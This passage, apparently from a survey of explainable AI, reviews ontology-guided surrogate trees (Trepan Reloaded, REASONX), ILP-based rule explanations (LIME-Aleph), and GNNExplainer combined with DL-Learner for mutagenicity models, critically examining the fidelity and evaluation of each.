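For the three classifiers in the "smoking weed" table, the result is 0.8 if the classifier needs both words, −0.8 if either word is enough, and 0 if only "weed" counts. A tweet with twelve different words has 66 pairs, and testing all of them takes 79 queries, far fewer than the 5,000 that LIME makes by default, so there is little reason to use an ontology to choose pairs in tweets. A complaint with 285 different words would need more than 40,000 queries. An ontology could greatly reduce that number by suggesting which pairs to test first, as long as some of the remaining queries test pairs it does not link.

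## Trepan Reloaded and REASONX: background knowledge in surrogate decision trees

In Doctor XAI, the ontology affects the records that a decision tree learns from, but not how the tree grows or what people can ask about it. Trepan Reloaded uses formal knowledge while growing the tree, favouring general concepts over narrow ones. REASONX combines a finished tree with formally stated facts to answer questions, such as what a rejected loan applicant would have to change.

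### How Trepan builds a tree

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced Trepan, which approximates a trained neural network with a decision tree. An ordinary tree learner has a fixed set of labelled examples, and each test divides them into smaller groups. If only 12 of 600 loan applicants reach a point deep in the tree, the learner has to choose the next test using only those 12. Trepan avoids this problem because it can use the network to label as many new examples as it needs. Craven's doctoral thesis (1996) therefore treats extracting a readable model as a learning task.

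The algorithm has five steps:

1. Trepan replaces the classes in the training data with the network's answers and puts the root of the tree in a queue.
2. It takes the most promising node from the queue and draws new examples that meet all the conditions on the path to that node. It samples them from distributions based on the training data, and the network labels them.
3. It scores the possible tests at this node and adds the best one to the tree.
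4. It puts each new branch in the queue, unless the network gives nearly all the examples there the same answer.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit.

Trepan is model-agnostic, so it isn't limited to neural networks. It usually scores a test by its information gain. For a feature $X$ that divides a set of examples $S$ into groups $S_j$, this is

$$IG(X,S)=H(S)-\sum_j\frac{|S_j|}{|S|}\,H(S_j),\qquad H(S)=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

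where $p_c$ is the share of examples that the network assigns to class $c$. The entropy $H$ is 0 if all examples have the same label and 1 if two classes are equally common. A test has a high gain if it produces groups with mostly uniform labels.

### Preferring general concepts

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, changed only this score. They assumed that people understand a tree more easily if it tests general concepts, so they reduced the gain of features with high information content. Unlike ReEx, Trepan Reloaded calculates information content without annotations, by counting the concepts below a feature in the ontology $T$:

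$$IC(X)=1-\frac{\log|\mathrm{subConcepts}(X)|}{\log|\mathrm{sub}(T)|},\qquad IG'(X,S)=\bigl(1-IC(X)\bigr)\,IG(X,S)$$

Here $\mathrm{sub}(T)$ contains all the concepts in the ontology, and $\mathrm{subConcepts}(X)$ contains $X$, every concept below it and the empty concept, which has no members. If a feature has no concept in the ontology, $IG'$ is 0.

Confalonieri and colleagues use a small loan ontology with 13 concepts as an example. "Entity" has a count of 12, which gives an information content of 0.03 (they print 0.04). "Loan applicant" has only the empty concept below it, so its count is 2 and its information content is 0.73. "Gender" also has "male" and "female" below it, so its count is 4 and its information content is 0.46.

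Now suppose a network approves 50 of 100 loan applicants. Half of the applicants are married, and half are men. Suppose also that "married", like "loan applicant", is a concept with nothing below it.

| | Married | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the two groups of 50 | 40 and 10 | 37 and 13 |
| Information gain | 0.278 | 0.173 |
| Factor $1-IC$ | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Weighted gain | 0.075 | 0.094 |

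Trepan would test whether the applicant is married, because this separates approvals from rejections better, but Trepan Reloaded would test gender. Gender's factor is twice as large, since the logarithm of 4 is twice the logarithm of 2, so gender wins whenever its gain is more than half that of being married. The size of the ontology doesn't affect this choice, because every feature's factor has the same denominator.

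Something similar happened in Trepan Reloaded's loan example, where the small tree tests gender first because the ontology treats gender as more abstract than being married or self-employed. But a concept's generality depends on how someone wrote the ontology. If "married" and "unmarried" had been entered as two concepts below "marital status", marital status would have had the same factor as gender, and the choice between them would have depended on the ordinary gain.

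The psychological argument for general concepts is also weaker than it looks. Confalonieri and colleagues cite a 1976 study of categories by Eleanor Rosch and others, best known for finding that people most readily use a middle level, such as "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". Trepan Reloaded's formula always favours the broader concept, with no preference for a middle level.

Missing concepts have an even stronger effect than broad ones. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded could not use either feature, however much the network relied on it. A bank's customer would probably want to know about credit history first.

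The tree still tests only the network's original inputs, because the ontology changes which features Trepan Reloaded prioritizes but doesn't combine them. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest grouping features into more abstract concepts when there are too many to show separately. They also describe Concept Tree, an earlier variant of Trepan that uses groups of related economic variables, though its developers did not test whether people found the trees easier to read.

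### Sixty-three people and twelve trees

To test their assumption, the researchers trained one network on a dataset of heart disease patients and another on loan applications. They wrote an ontology for each, with 29 classes for heart disease and 28 for loans. They used Trepan and then Trepan Reloaded to each extract a small, a medium and a large tree from each network, with up to 10, 20 and 30 tests. This gave six pairs of trees.

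The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Of these, 34 worked with loan trees and 29 with heart disease trees. Their average age was 33, 46 were women, 28 had a PhD, and 47 already knew something about decision trees, so they were far more educated than most bank customers or patients. They did four tasks online without knowing which trees came from which method:

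- **Classification:** use the tree to decide the class of a person described in a table.
- **Inspection:** judge whether a statement is true, for example that a man's level of education affects his eligibility for a loan.
- **Comparison:** rate which of two trees of the same size is easier to understand.
- **Empowerment:** say what a person could do, if anything, to change the tree's decision.

Participants also rated their confidence and the tree's understandability from 1 to 5 in the first two tasks.

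| Task | Measure | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| | Time (seconds) | 43.3 | 24.3 |
| | Confidence | 4.38 | 4.56 |
| | Understandability | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Inspection | Correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| | Time (seconds) | 28.4 | 21.3 |
| | Confidence | 4.10 | 4.36 |
| | Understandability | 3.83 | 4.20 |
| Empowerment | Correct answers | 49% | 67% |
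| | Time (seconds) | 117.5 | 57.8 |

In the first two tasks, the advantage of Trepan Reloaded was statistically significant for all four measures. The analysis of correct answers, times and understandability also accounted for a complexity score based on the number of leaves and branches, so smaller trees alone don't explain the result. In the comparison task, participants preferred the small and medium trees from Trepan Reloaded, but for large trees the preference was clear only in the loan domain. In the empowerment task, the gain in correct answers was also significant only for loans, although participants answered faster in both domains. Their written answers were also closer in meaning to the correct ones, as measured by a language-processing program.

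The size of the time savings is less certain. With Trepan, the classification times had a mean of 43 seconds and a standard deviation of 65, so a few very slow answers probably raised the mean. The statistical analysis used logarithms, which reduces the influence of such answers. For the same participants, *TREPAN Reloaded* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2019) had reported inspection times of 35.9 and 26.6 seconds instead of 28.4 and 21.3, but the difference between the methods is similar.

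The experiment is good evidence that people find these particular trees easier. It is weaker evidence about other trees, because the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not for other differences between the six pairs, such as which features they used. It also can't show whether general concepts caused the improvement, because leaving out features could have made some questions easier. For example, if a question in the inspection task is about education, the answer for a loan tree from Trepan Reloaded must be "no", because education can't appear in that tree.

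All the correct answers came from the trees. Participants never had to predict what the neural network would do, so they could have scored 100% with a tree that described the network badly.

### What the ontology cost in fidelity

Confalonieri and colleagues measured fidelity as the percentage of test cases in which the tree's output matched the network's. They also trained trees directly on the data with C4.5, a standard algorithm.

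| | Heart disease | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of Trepan | 89.25% | 92.75% |
| Fidelity of Trepan Reloaded | 88.17% | 92.64% |
| Accuracy of the network | 94.65% | 85.98% |
| Accuracy of Trepan | 86.02% | 82.43% |
| Accuracy of Trepan Reloaded | 82.80% | 80.87% |
| Accuracy of C4.5 | 81.97% | 80.48% |

The ontology lowered fidelity by 1.08 percentage points for heart disease and by 0.11 for loans. The heart disease percentages are consistent with a test set of 93 patients. If that was its size, each tree from Trepan Reloaded disagreed with the network about one more patient, on average, than a tree built without the ontology. The researchers consider this a small loss in exchange for trees that people can understand. Both methods also produced much simpler trees than C4.5, which is a reason to extract a tree from a network even when training data are available.

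For loans, the two methods produced trees that test different features but agree with the network almost equally often, so we can't tell from fidelity which features the network relies on. The features may carry overlapping information, or the network may give most applicants the same answer, which almost any tree could imitate. The fidelity of a tree that always predicts the network's more common answer would help distinguish these explanations, but the results don't include it.

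This matters for finding bias, one use that Confalonieri and colleagues propose. They point out that a tree containing gender could reveal discrimination. But Trepan Reloaded gives gender extra weight because of its position in the ontology, so gender can reach the top of the tree even when another feature explains the network's answers better. Anyone auditing a network for discrimination should at least compare the result with an ordinary Trepan tree.

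### Asking questions about a finished tree

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), short for "reason to explain", starts from a decision tree that has already been grown and translates each path from root to leaf into a list of linear inequalities. The user adds conditions of the same form, and REASONX finds the cases that satisfy all of them. It uses constraint logic programming, in which a programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and a solver searches for solutions.

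The tree can have three different relations to the classifier:

- In the first mode, the tree is the classifier. REASONX is useful here because a large tree is hard to read even though nothing in it is hidden.
- In the second, the tree is a global surrogate for another classifier, such as a neural network.
- In the third, it is a local surrogate, like the trees in Doctor XAI.

Only the second and third modes are model-agnostic. In the first, the tree is the classifier, so any answer that follows from the tree is true of the classifier.

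Background knowledge takes the form of linear constraints. If $F$ is the actual person and $CE$ is a "contrastive example", a similar case with a different outcome, a user can write:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $CE.\mathit{birthplace}=F.\mathit{birthplace}$ | Nobody can change their birthplace |
| $CE.\mathit{age}\ge F.\mathit{age}$ | People don't get younger |
| $0\le CE.\mathit{age}\le 120$ | Ages have limits |

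REASONX adds other constraints automatically, for example that a person has exactly one type of employer. None of this requires a hierarchy of concepts. The constraints concern the classifier's own features and can't express nonlinear relations between them, such as body mass index being weight divided by the square of height.

### A contrastive query, step by step

State and colleagues illustrate a query with a tree that has a single test, $x_1+x_2<5$. Suppose a bank rejects applicants for whom the test is true, where $x_1$ is years in their current job and $x_2$ is savings in thousands of euros. An applicant with two years in the job and savings of 2,000 euros wants to know what would have led to approval without more time in the job.

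1. The applicant's values are $F.x_1=2$ and $F.x_2=2$. They add up to 4, so they fit the path to rejection.
2. The contrastive example has to fit the path to approval, so $CE.x_1+CE.x_2\ge 5$.
3. The time in the job must stay the same, so $CE.x_1=F.x_1$.
4. The solver combines the conditions and obtains $CE.x_1=2$ and $CE.x_2\ge 3$.
5. If the user asks for the closest example, REASONX minimises $|CE.x_1-F.x_1|+|CE.x_2-F.x_2|$. The result is $CE.x_2=3$, at a distance of 1.

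The applicant would have needed savings of at least 3,000 euros. Without the third condition, one more year in the job would have been an equally close answer.

A query can also fail. In another example, the tree gives the other class only to cases whose first feature is at most 1,043.5, and the case in question has a value of 1,100. If the user requires this feature to stay the same, REASONX returns "No answer". This is useful to an applicant because it means no permitted change would alter the tree's decision.

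The user doesn't have to fill in every value. If they leave the applicant's savings open, step 4 gives the same result, which now applies to everyone the tree rejects after two years in the job. A query can also involve two trees. If the bank retrains its model and the threshold rises from 5 to 6, an example that satisfies both trees needs savings of at least 4,000 euros. State and colleagues show the same effect with trees trained on two halves of Adult Income, a dataset for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. One of the thresholds for capital gains was 5,095.5 in one tree and 5,119 in the other, so a change just large enough for the first tree could fail with the second.

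Mistakes in the background knowledge have different effects in the two systems. A badly designed hierarchy changes the tree that Trepan Reloaded builds, and readers can't tell from that tree which tests the hierarchy favoured. A wrong constraint in REASONX removes answers that should be possible, but the tree stays the same, and the user can withdraw the constraint and ask again.

### Fidelity near the boundary

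State and colleagues tested REASONX on five income and credit datasets. They used trees with at most three tests on any path and tried to explain 100 cases from each dataset. "Answered" in the table is the share of cases for which REASONX found at least one contrastive rule.

| Dataset | Global surrogate: fidelity | Answered | Local surrogate: fidelity | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.921 | 0.93 | 0.946 | 1.00 |
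| South German Credit | 0.767 | 0.77 | 0.952 | 0.65 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.983 | 0.99 | 0.874 | 1.00 |
| Default Credit Card Clients | 0.921 | 0.92 | 0.994 | 0.96 |
| Australian Credit Approval | 0.905 | 0.90 | 0.991 | 0.80 |

For global surrogates, the two columns are nearly identical because REASONX gives no answer when the tree and the classifier disagree about the case. Local surrogates can fail for another reason. On South German Credit, their fidelity was 0.952, but REASONX answered only 65% of the queries, which State and colleagues attribute to neighbourhoods that don't cross the classifier's decision boundary. If the classifier assigns every nearby case to the same class, a tree with no tests matches it perfectly but can't show what would change the class. State and colleagues also varied only continuous features when they created the neighbourhoods, so the local explanations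 treat categories such as type of employer as fixed, even if the user never specified this.

The researchers then compared REASONX with DiCE, which generates contrastive examples, on Adult Income. With a global surrogate and no constraints, the closest example from REASONX was at an average distance of 0.047 to 0.065, depending on tree depth, compared with between 0.82 and 1.04 for DiCE. DiCE found an example for every case, and REASONX found one for 96%.

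REASONX's apparently large advantage is based on distances to the boundary of the surrogate tree. The closest contrastive example lies right at that boundary, so a small error in the tree can put it on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. An applicant who followed the example exactly might still be rejected. State and colleagues acknowledge that the tree only approximates the classifier's boundary, but the comparison doesn't include the number of REASONX examples that changed the classifier's answer.

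They also compared rules for why a case received its prediction with those from Anchors.

| | Anchors | REASONX |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.89–0.93 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Coverage | 0.17–0.23 | 0.51–0.69 |
| Cases answered | 100% | 70–92% |
| Average number of conditions | 1.6–2.7 | 3.0–4.2 |
| Time (seconds) | about 0.3 | 0.009–0.016 |

Precision is the estimated probability that a rule gives the right prediction, and coverage is the share of all cases the rule applies to. REASONX scores higher than Anchors on both, but it gives an explanation only when the surrogate is confident enough, so its averages leave out many difficult cases. Raising the required confidence increased coverage, probably because the remaining explanations came from a few large groups of easy cases. REASONX is also faster, partly because its surrogate already exists, while Anchors has to query the classifier again for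 each explanation.

REASONX can check a contrastive rule against the classifier by drawing 10,000 random points that satisfy the rule and reporting the share that the classifier assigns to the class the rule predicts. For one rule about a surrogate of XGBoost, a large ensemble of decision trees, the share was 0.998, although the surrogate's overall fidelity was only 0.921. If the rule describes a single point, REASONX submits that point to the classifier, which would reveal whether a closest example is on the wrong side of the boundary.

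This check works only if the rule fixes all categories and limits every continuous feature to a range. Otherwise, REASONX reports fidelity as unavailable. REASONX also samples the permitted region uniformly and, like Kernel SHAP, ignores correlations between features. A rule could therefore score highly because it works for unrealistic combinations of age, working hours and capital gains, even if it often fails for real applicants.

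## Learning logical descriptions from the parts an explainer selects

The rules from REASONX compare features such as age and savings with thresholds, but some classifiers depend on how the parts of an input are arranged. Rabold (2024), in *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, gives the example of a broken thigh bone. A break in the middle of the bone may need only a cast and a few months' rest, while a break in its neck can require a prosthesis. A heat map can highlight the break in an image, but it doesn't describe where the break is in relation to the rest of the bone.

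Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a type of machine learning that produces logical rules, which can express such relations. An ILP program receives positive examples, negative examples and background facts. It looks for rules that, together with the facts, imply as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. In an example from *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (2022), Alice is happy, but Bob, Claire and Dave are not. From facts about who builds with Lego and who enjoys it, a program can learn

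$$\mathit{happy}(A)\leftarrow \mathit{lego\_builder}(A)\wedge \mathit{enjoys\_lego}(A)$$

The variable $A$ can stand for anyone, so the rule also applies to people outside the examples.

ILP programs work with facts and can't process pixels or other raw data, so an image must be turned into facts before they can help explain an image classifier. A photograph contains far more possible facts than a program can search, but an explainer can limit the search to the parts that mattered for the prediction. LIME-Aleph does this for images, and a method developed at Siemens does it for molecules.

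### Rules about regions of an image

Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2018), in *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP*, combined LIME with Aleph, an ILP program. LIME's linear model can only add up the effects of separate regions, but an Aleph rule can require several conditions at once. They also changed how Aleph scores its rules, so that the score depends on how similar each example is to the image being explained, which is the same idea as LIME's distance weight.

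Rabold's doctoral thesis describes a version in which LIME finds the regions that influenced the prediction. The program then writes those regions and their spatial relations as facts, and Aleph learns a rule from them. The thesis illustrates this with simple pictures of blocks, where the concepts to explain are "left of" and "tower".

Suppose a classifier accepts a picture if it contains a blue block to the left of a red one. LIME would highlight both blocks, but it would also do so for a classifier that needs the two colours in any order. A rule can distinguish the two classifiers:

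$$\mathit{accept}(X)\leftarrow \mathit{has}(X,A)\wedge \mathit{has}(X,B)\wedge \mathit{blue}(A)\wedge \mathit{red}(B)\wedge \mathit{left\_of}(A,B)$$

Whether Aleph has any evidence for the last condition depends on the altered pictures it learns from.

| Picture | Classifier that needs blue left of red | Classifier that needs both colours |
|---|---|---|
| Original | accepts | accepts |
| Blue block greyed out | rejects | rejects |
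| Red block greyed out | rejects | rejects |
| Both greyed out | rejects | rejects |
| Blocks swapped | rejects | accepts |

The first four rows are the copies LIME usually makes, and the two classifiers give the same answer on each. LIME removes blocks but doesn't move them, so the blue block is to the left of the red one in every copy that contains both. Aleph's rule would therefore fit these copies equally well with or without "left of". Only the last row distinguishes the two classifiers, so a system that explains relations has to rearrange parts as well as remove them.

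In photographs, the regions also need names. In his master's thesis, *Enriching LIME with Inductive Logic Programming* (2023, submitted in 2018), Rabold tested "LIME-Aleph 2.0" on photographs of a goldfish and a school bus. With only automatic labels, the rules for the goldfish referred to the colours olive, chocolate, saddle brown and orange, and to super-pixels 15 and 37. Orange is a plausible reason to recognise a goldfish, but the super-pixel numbers identify regions only in that one photograph.

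Rabold therefore built a website where people can label super-pixels and enter relations between them, and he reports that these labels make the rules easier to understand. But the labels don't make the rules more accurate descriptions of the classifier. If someone labels an orange region "fin", Aleph can learn a rule about fins even though the network responds only to the colour. The program would have to change the colour and the shape separately to test which one affects the network's output.

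Researchers later looked for other sources of names. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021) combines ILP with concept analysis, which finds where a network has learned to represent a concept such as an eye. This requires access to the network's internal values, so the method is no longer model-agnostic. In 2022, Rabold tried to reduce the labelling work by generalizing from a small set of human annotations to a larger set of images. That year, he and his colleagues also studied which forms of explanation help people with different needs.

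Shakerin and Gupta use LIME and ILP to explain a whole model instead of one prediction. Their algorithm, LIME-FOLD, uses LIME to select the most important features for each prediction by an XGBoost model, then learns rules from the reduced data. The rules can include exceptions, as in "birds fly unless they are penguins". On standard benchmark datasets, they report significantly better classification scores and far fewer rules than Aleph. A short set of rules is easier to read, but it can't include a feature that LIME wrongly discards.

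### From a molecule to a class expression

LIME-Aleph takes its vocabulary from colour names or from whoever labels the image. *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* (Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues, 2021) instead uses an existing ontology of chemical structures to explain a network that predicts whether a compound causes mutations in a species of *Salmonella* bacteria.

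The classifier is a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. It starts with a list of numbers for each atom. Each layer recalculates an atom's numbers from its previous numbers and those of its neighbours. The network has three layers, so an atom's final numbers depend on atoms up to three bonds away.

GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the molecule that accounts for the prediction. For a part $S$ and a prediction $Y$, it maximises the mutual information

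$$I(Y;S)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid S)$$

The first term is fixed once the network is trained, so GNNExplainer in effect looks for the part that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction. It outputs a list of important atom types and a drawing of the molecule with the important bonds marked. A chemist may recognise a carbon ring or a nitrogen dioxide group in the drawing, but GNNExplainer doesn't name them.

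Himmelhuber and colleagues turn this output into a description as follows:

1. The network classifies the molecules, and GNNExplainer marks the important parts of each.
2. A program writes every molecule into the ontology, including its atoms, its bonds and any known structures it contains. For a methyl group, it looks for a carbon atom bonded to three hydrogen atoms and records which three bonds form the group.
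3. The program does the same for the marked part of each molecule.
4. DL-Learner, an ILP program for ontologies, searches for class expressions that fit the molecules the network assigns to one class and not the others.

People have to write the functions that recognise structures, though only once for each field. DL-Learner can't use the name of a structure that has no such function.

The examples in step 4 are labelled with the network's predictions rather than laboratory results, so the expressions describe the network's behaviour. Unlike ReEx, which uses only the important genes, DL-Learner scores each expression on all the training molecules, so an expression that fits both predicted classes equally well gets a poor score.

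### Whole molecules and marked parts

DL-Learner searches twice. The first search uses whole molecules and produces what Himmelhuber and colleagues call input-output explainer classes. This search doesn't use GNNExplainer, so the expressions only show which structures tend to occur with which prediction. The second search uses only the parts GNNExplainer marked and produces importance explainer classes.

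They learned the expressions from 530 molecules and applied them to another 800. In the table, accuracy is how often an expression matched the network's predictions during learning, and "applies to" is the average share of molecules that an expression fitted.

| Learned from | Predicted class | Expressions | Accuracy | Applies to | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole molecules | mutagenic | 10 | 0.56 | 64% | 0.88 |
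| Whole molecules | not mutagenic | 5 | 0.59 | 9% | 0.82 |
| Marked parts | mutagenic | 4 | 0.77 | 86% | 0.99 |
| Marked parts | not mutagenic | 7 | 0.56 | 41% | 0.81 |

Each predicted class contained half of the molecules, so the accuracy of an expression is

$$\frac12+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

where $a$ is the share of molecules in the intended class that it fits, and $b$ is the share in the other class. An accuracy of 0.56 therefore means that an expression fitted only 12 percentage points more of one class than of the other. Himmelhuber and colleagues kept every expression with an accuracy above 0.50. That is a very low bar, because an expression with no connection to the network's predictions would pass it about half the time.

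For mutagenic predictions, the expressions from whole molecules included "has some six-carbon ring", "has some nitrogen dioxide group", "has some ring of size 5" and "has some phenanthrene", a structure of three fused rings. The four expressions from marked parts were "has some carbon atom" and the equivalents for hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. These four had the highest average accuracy but are hardly useful to a chemist. "Has some carbon atom" fitted every molecule in the test, so it can't explain why the network classified only some of them as mutagenic.

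The expressions' accuracy of 0.77 comes from the marks. GNNExplainer apparently marked these atoms more often when the network predicted "mutagenic" than when it didn't. Himmelhuber and colleagues take the high accuracy as a sign that the expressions matter for the network's decisions. But GNNExplainer chooses its marks to fit the prediction, so the marks for the two classes are much easier to tell apart than the whole molecules are. A fairer test would compare these expressions with ones learned from random parts of the same size and from a second explainer's marks.

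The two searches can also produce the same explanation for opposite predictions. DL-Learner gives "has some six-carbon ring" as an explanation for mutagenic predictions when it uses whole molecules, and for non-mutagenic predictions when it uses marked parts. Both can be statistically correct, since such rings may be more common in molecules that the network classifies as mutagenic, while GNNExplainer may mark them more often in the others. But a chemist learns little from this pair of explanations about how the network uses the ring.

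Phenanthrene, a strong sign of mutagenicity in real compounds, is the researchers' main example of a structure that the combined method finds and GNNExplainer misses. It can't be identified from GNNExplainer's output, so the evidence that the network relies on it comes only from whole molecules. Phenanthrene consists of six-membered carbon rings, so a network that responds to such rings would also tend to call compounds with phenanthrene mutagenic. No atom in phenanthrene is within three bonds of all the others, so the network could detect the full structure only by combining information from several atoms. To test whether phenanthrene has an effect of its own, one could compare it with anthracene, which has the same three rings in a straight line.

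Himmelhuber and colleagues also ran DL-Learner in place of the network. Its best rule was that a compound is mutagenic if it has a nitrogen dioxide group or at least three fused rings. This rule was right for 65.76% of compounds, compared with 78% for the network trained on the same data. The rule combines two conditions with "or", which suggests that a combined expression could also describe the network better than any single one. Himmelhuber and colleagues don't report how often the network agrees with all 26 expressions together, which would be comparable to the fidelity of a surrogate tree.

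### Why a molecule has a ring of size 5

When an expression fits a molecule, the system gives a justification, which is a smallest set of statements from which the fit follows. For one molecule and the expression "has some ring of size 5", it consists of four statements:

| Statement | Source |
|---|---|
| Molecule 1 has the structure 1_1_1. | the program that recognises structures |
| Structure 1_1_1 is a hetero-aromatic five-membered ring. | the program that recognises structures |
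| Every hetero-aromatic five-membered ring is a ring of size 5. | the ontology |
| The expression covers everything that has some ring of size 5. | DL-Learner |

A hetero-aromatic ring contains at least one atom other than carbon. The second and third statements imply that the structure is a ring of size 5. The first establishes that molecule 1 has this structure, and the fourth establishes that the expression therefore covers the molecule. The conclusion requires all four statements. When an expression has several justifications, the system uses one with the fewest statements. Every justification had at least three statements; 20% of the expressions needed four and 8% needed five.

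This is more helpful than a bare label because a chemist can see which ring the system refers to and check each step. Himmelhuber and colleagues also write that justifications provide causality. The four statements explain why the molecule fits the expression, but none of them includes the network's prediction, and they would still be true if the network had predicted the opposite or ignored the ring.

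This network may also be unable to detect ring size at all. Decalin consists of two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl of two five-membered carbon rings joined by a bond. Both have ten carbon and eighteen hydrogen atoms. In both, two carbon atoms are each bonded to three other carbons, and the other eight are each bonded to two. The neighbours of these atoms also match, as do the neighbours of those neighbours.

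A network that starts with atom types and repeatedly combines each atom's values with those of its neighbours must calculate the same values for both molecules, however many layers it has. It would therefore make the same prediction for both, although only bicyclopentyl has a ring of size 5. The expression can still be a useful summary if five-membered rings in the dataset tend to contain particular atoms or have particular neighbours. But the network would then be responding to those atoms and neighbours, and "ring of size 5" would be the ontology's description of a feature that usually occurs with them.

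### Fidelity as overlap with the explainer's output

The fidelity column in the table does not measure agreement with the network's predictions, as fidelity does for Trepan Reloaded. Himmelhuber and colleagues use the word for the overlap between an expression and GNNExplainer's marks. Let $E$ be the set of bonds or atoms that a molecule needs in order to fit the expression, and $M$ the set that GNNExplainer marked. Then

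$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{|E\cap M|}{|E|}$$

For "has some methyl group", $E$ contains the three bonds between the carbon atom and its hydrogen atoms. If GNNExplainer marks two of them, fidelity is 2/3. If it marks none, the molecule still has a methyl group, but GNNExplainer's output gives no evidence that the network used it.

This check improves on ReEx, which has none. Average fidelity ranged from 0.64 for "has some five-carbon ring" to 1.00 for expressions such as "has some hydrogen atom". Rare expressions can also score highly, as with "has some phosphorus atom", which fitted only 4% of molecules but had a fidelity of 1.00.

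The formula favours simple expressions, though. An expression about a single atom gets full marks if that atom is marked, whereas one about a ring requires all of the ring's bonds to be marked. The formula also doesn't penalise an expression for leaving out most of what GNNExplainer marked. Suppose GNNExplainer marks 12 bonds, including two of the methyl group's three. Fidelity is 0.67, but the expression accounts for only two of the 12 marked bonds, or 0.17. If GNNExplainer marked the whole molecule, every expression that fits would have a fidelity of 1. Publishing the share of the marked parts that the expression covers, $|E\cap M|/|M|$, would reveal both problems.

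### Correct and incorrect predictions

Himmelhuber and colleagues tested their measure by comparing molecules that the network had classified correctly with those it had classified incorrectly.

| Network's prediction | Molecules | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic, correct | 371 | 0.96 |
| Mutagenic, wrong | 29 | 0.66 |
| Not mutagenic, correct | 374 | 0.82 |
| Not mutagenic, wrong | 26 | 0.44 |

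Fidelity was 30 percentage points lower for wrong mutagenic predictions and 38 points lower for wrong non-mutagenic ones. Low fidelity could therefore be a practical warning sign, although there were only 55 wrong predictions and the researchers say the difference may not be enough to identify individual mistakes. Choosing a threshold for such a warning would require knowing the spread of the scores as well as their averages.

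A faithful explanation should have high fidelity even when the prediction is wrong. If the network wrongly classifies a compound as mutagenic because of its nitrogen dioxide group, for example, the explanation should include that group. The researchers regard the lower scores for wrong predictions as evidence that the measure is valid, since a system should not produce convincing explanations for such predictions. But the lower scores more likely mean that the network's mistakes follow patterns that the 26 expressions don't cover, or that GNNExplainer's marks are less reliable for unusual molecules.

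They also found a correlation of 0.88 between accuracy and fidelity among the expressions from marked parts, and of 0.50 when they included the other expressions. The 0.88 comes from at most 11 expressions. The four about single atoms in mutagenic molecules scored highest on both measures, so they could account for much of the correlation.

### When the explainer is wrong

The method depends on GNNExplainer, which works with many kinds of graph neural network but not with every classifier. Himmelhuber and colleagues call it model-agnostic in this narrower sense. It can't explain a random forest that receives a table of chemical measurements, because a table has no edges to mark. Any explainer that selects part of a graph could replace GNNExplainer without changes to the ontology or DL-Learner.

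A more serious limit is that fidelity compares one explanation with another. If GNNExplainer marks the wrong bonds and DL-Learner describes those bonds perfectly, fidelity is 1 even though the description is false. Himmelhuber and colleagues say they assume GNNExplainer represents the network's decisions well. They chose it because it had outperformed other methods by 43% in explanation accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure how often it is right on these molecules.

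They also ran an indirect test, adding common structures from the ontology to the network's input and retraining it. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points, which they take as a sign that the chemical knowledge doesn't contradict the network's decisions. But retraining produced a different network with different inputs, so the result is weak evidence of which structures the original used.

A direct test would change the structure named in the explanation and query the original network again. Replacing a nitrogen dioxide group with a hydrogen atom is better than deleting bonds, because it can produce another real compound, while deleting bonds would often leave fragments unlike anything in the training data. If the replacement lowers the network's probability of "mutagenic" much more than removing other groups of similar size does, that is good evidence that the network relies on the group,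 whether or not GNNExplainer marked it.

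## Describing a classifier's outputs with knowledge graph queries

Himmelhuber and colleagues' search over whole molecules used only chemical descriptions and the network's predictions. *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, by Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues, presents a general method that uses the same kind of evidence and needs no feature attributions or perturbed inputs.

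Liartis and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a classifier that receives a recording of a cough and predicts whether the patient should seek medical advice. A feature attribution would mark parts of the audio signal, which means little to a doctor. But doctors can listen to a set of recordings and describe each one in clinical terms, such as "dry cough" or "sore throat", and a medical ontology can supply the relations between those terms. The researchers call a set of samples with such descriptions an explanation dataset. The classifier receives only the recordings, and the method looks for a description that fits the recordings the classifier assigned to one class and, ideally, no others.

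### From four images to a query

One of the paper's illustrations is a classifier that labels images with an animal and a household item "domestic animals". Suppose an explanation dataset for it has four images:

| Image | Recorded objects | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, sofa | domestic |
| 2 | elephant, chair | domestic |
| 3 | elephant, tree | not domestic |
| 4 | chair, table | not domestic |

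These descriptions form a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "image 2 depicts this object" and "this object is an elephant". The ontology adds that cats and elephants are animals, and that sofas, chairs and tables are household items.

A conjunctive query is a list of conditions joined by "and". For images with an animal and a household item, it is

$$q(x)=\exists y\,\exists z\,\bigl(\mathit{depicts}(x,y)\wedge \mathit{Animal}(y)\wedge \mathit{depicts}(x,z)\wedge \mathit{HouseholdItem}(z)\bigr)$$

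where $x$ is the image and $y$ and $z$ can be any objects. An image is a certain answer if the query is true of it in every situation that fits the recorded facts and the ontology. Image 2 is a certain answer even though nobody recorded an animal in it, because the ontology states that every elephant is an animal. Image 3 is not. There might be a chair behind the tree that nobody recorded, but the facts don't imply one.

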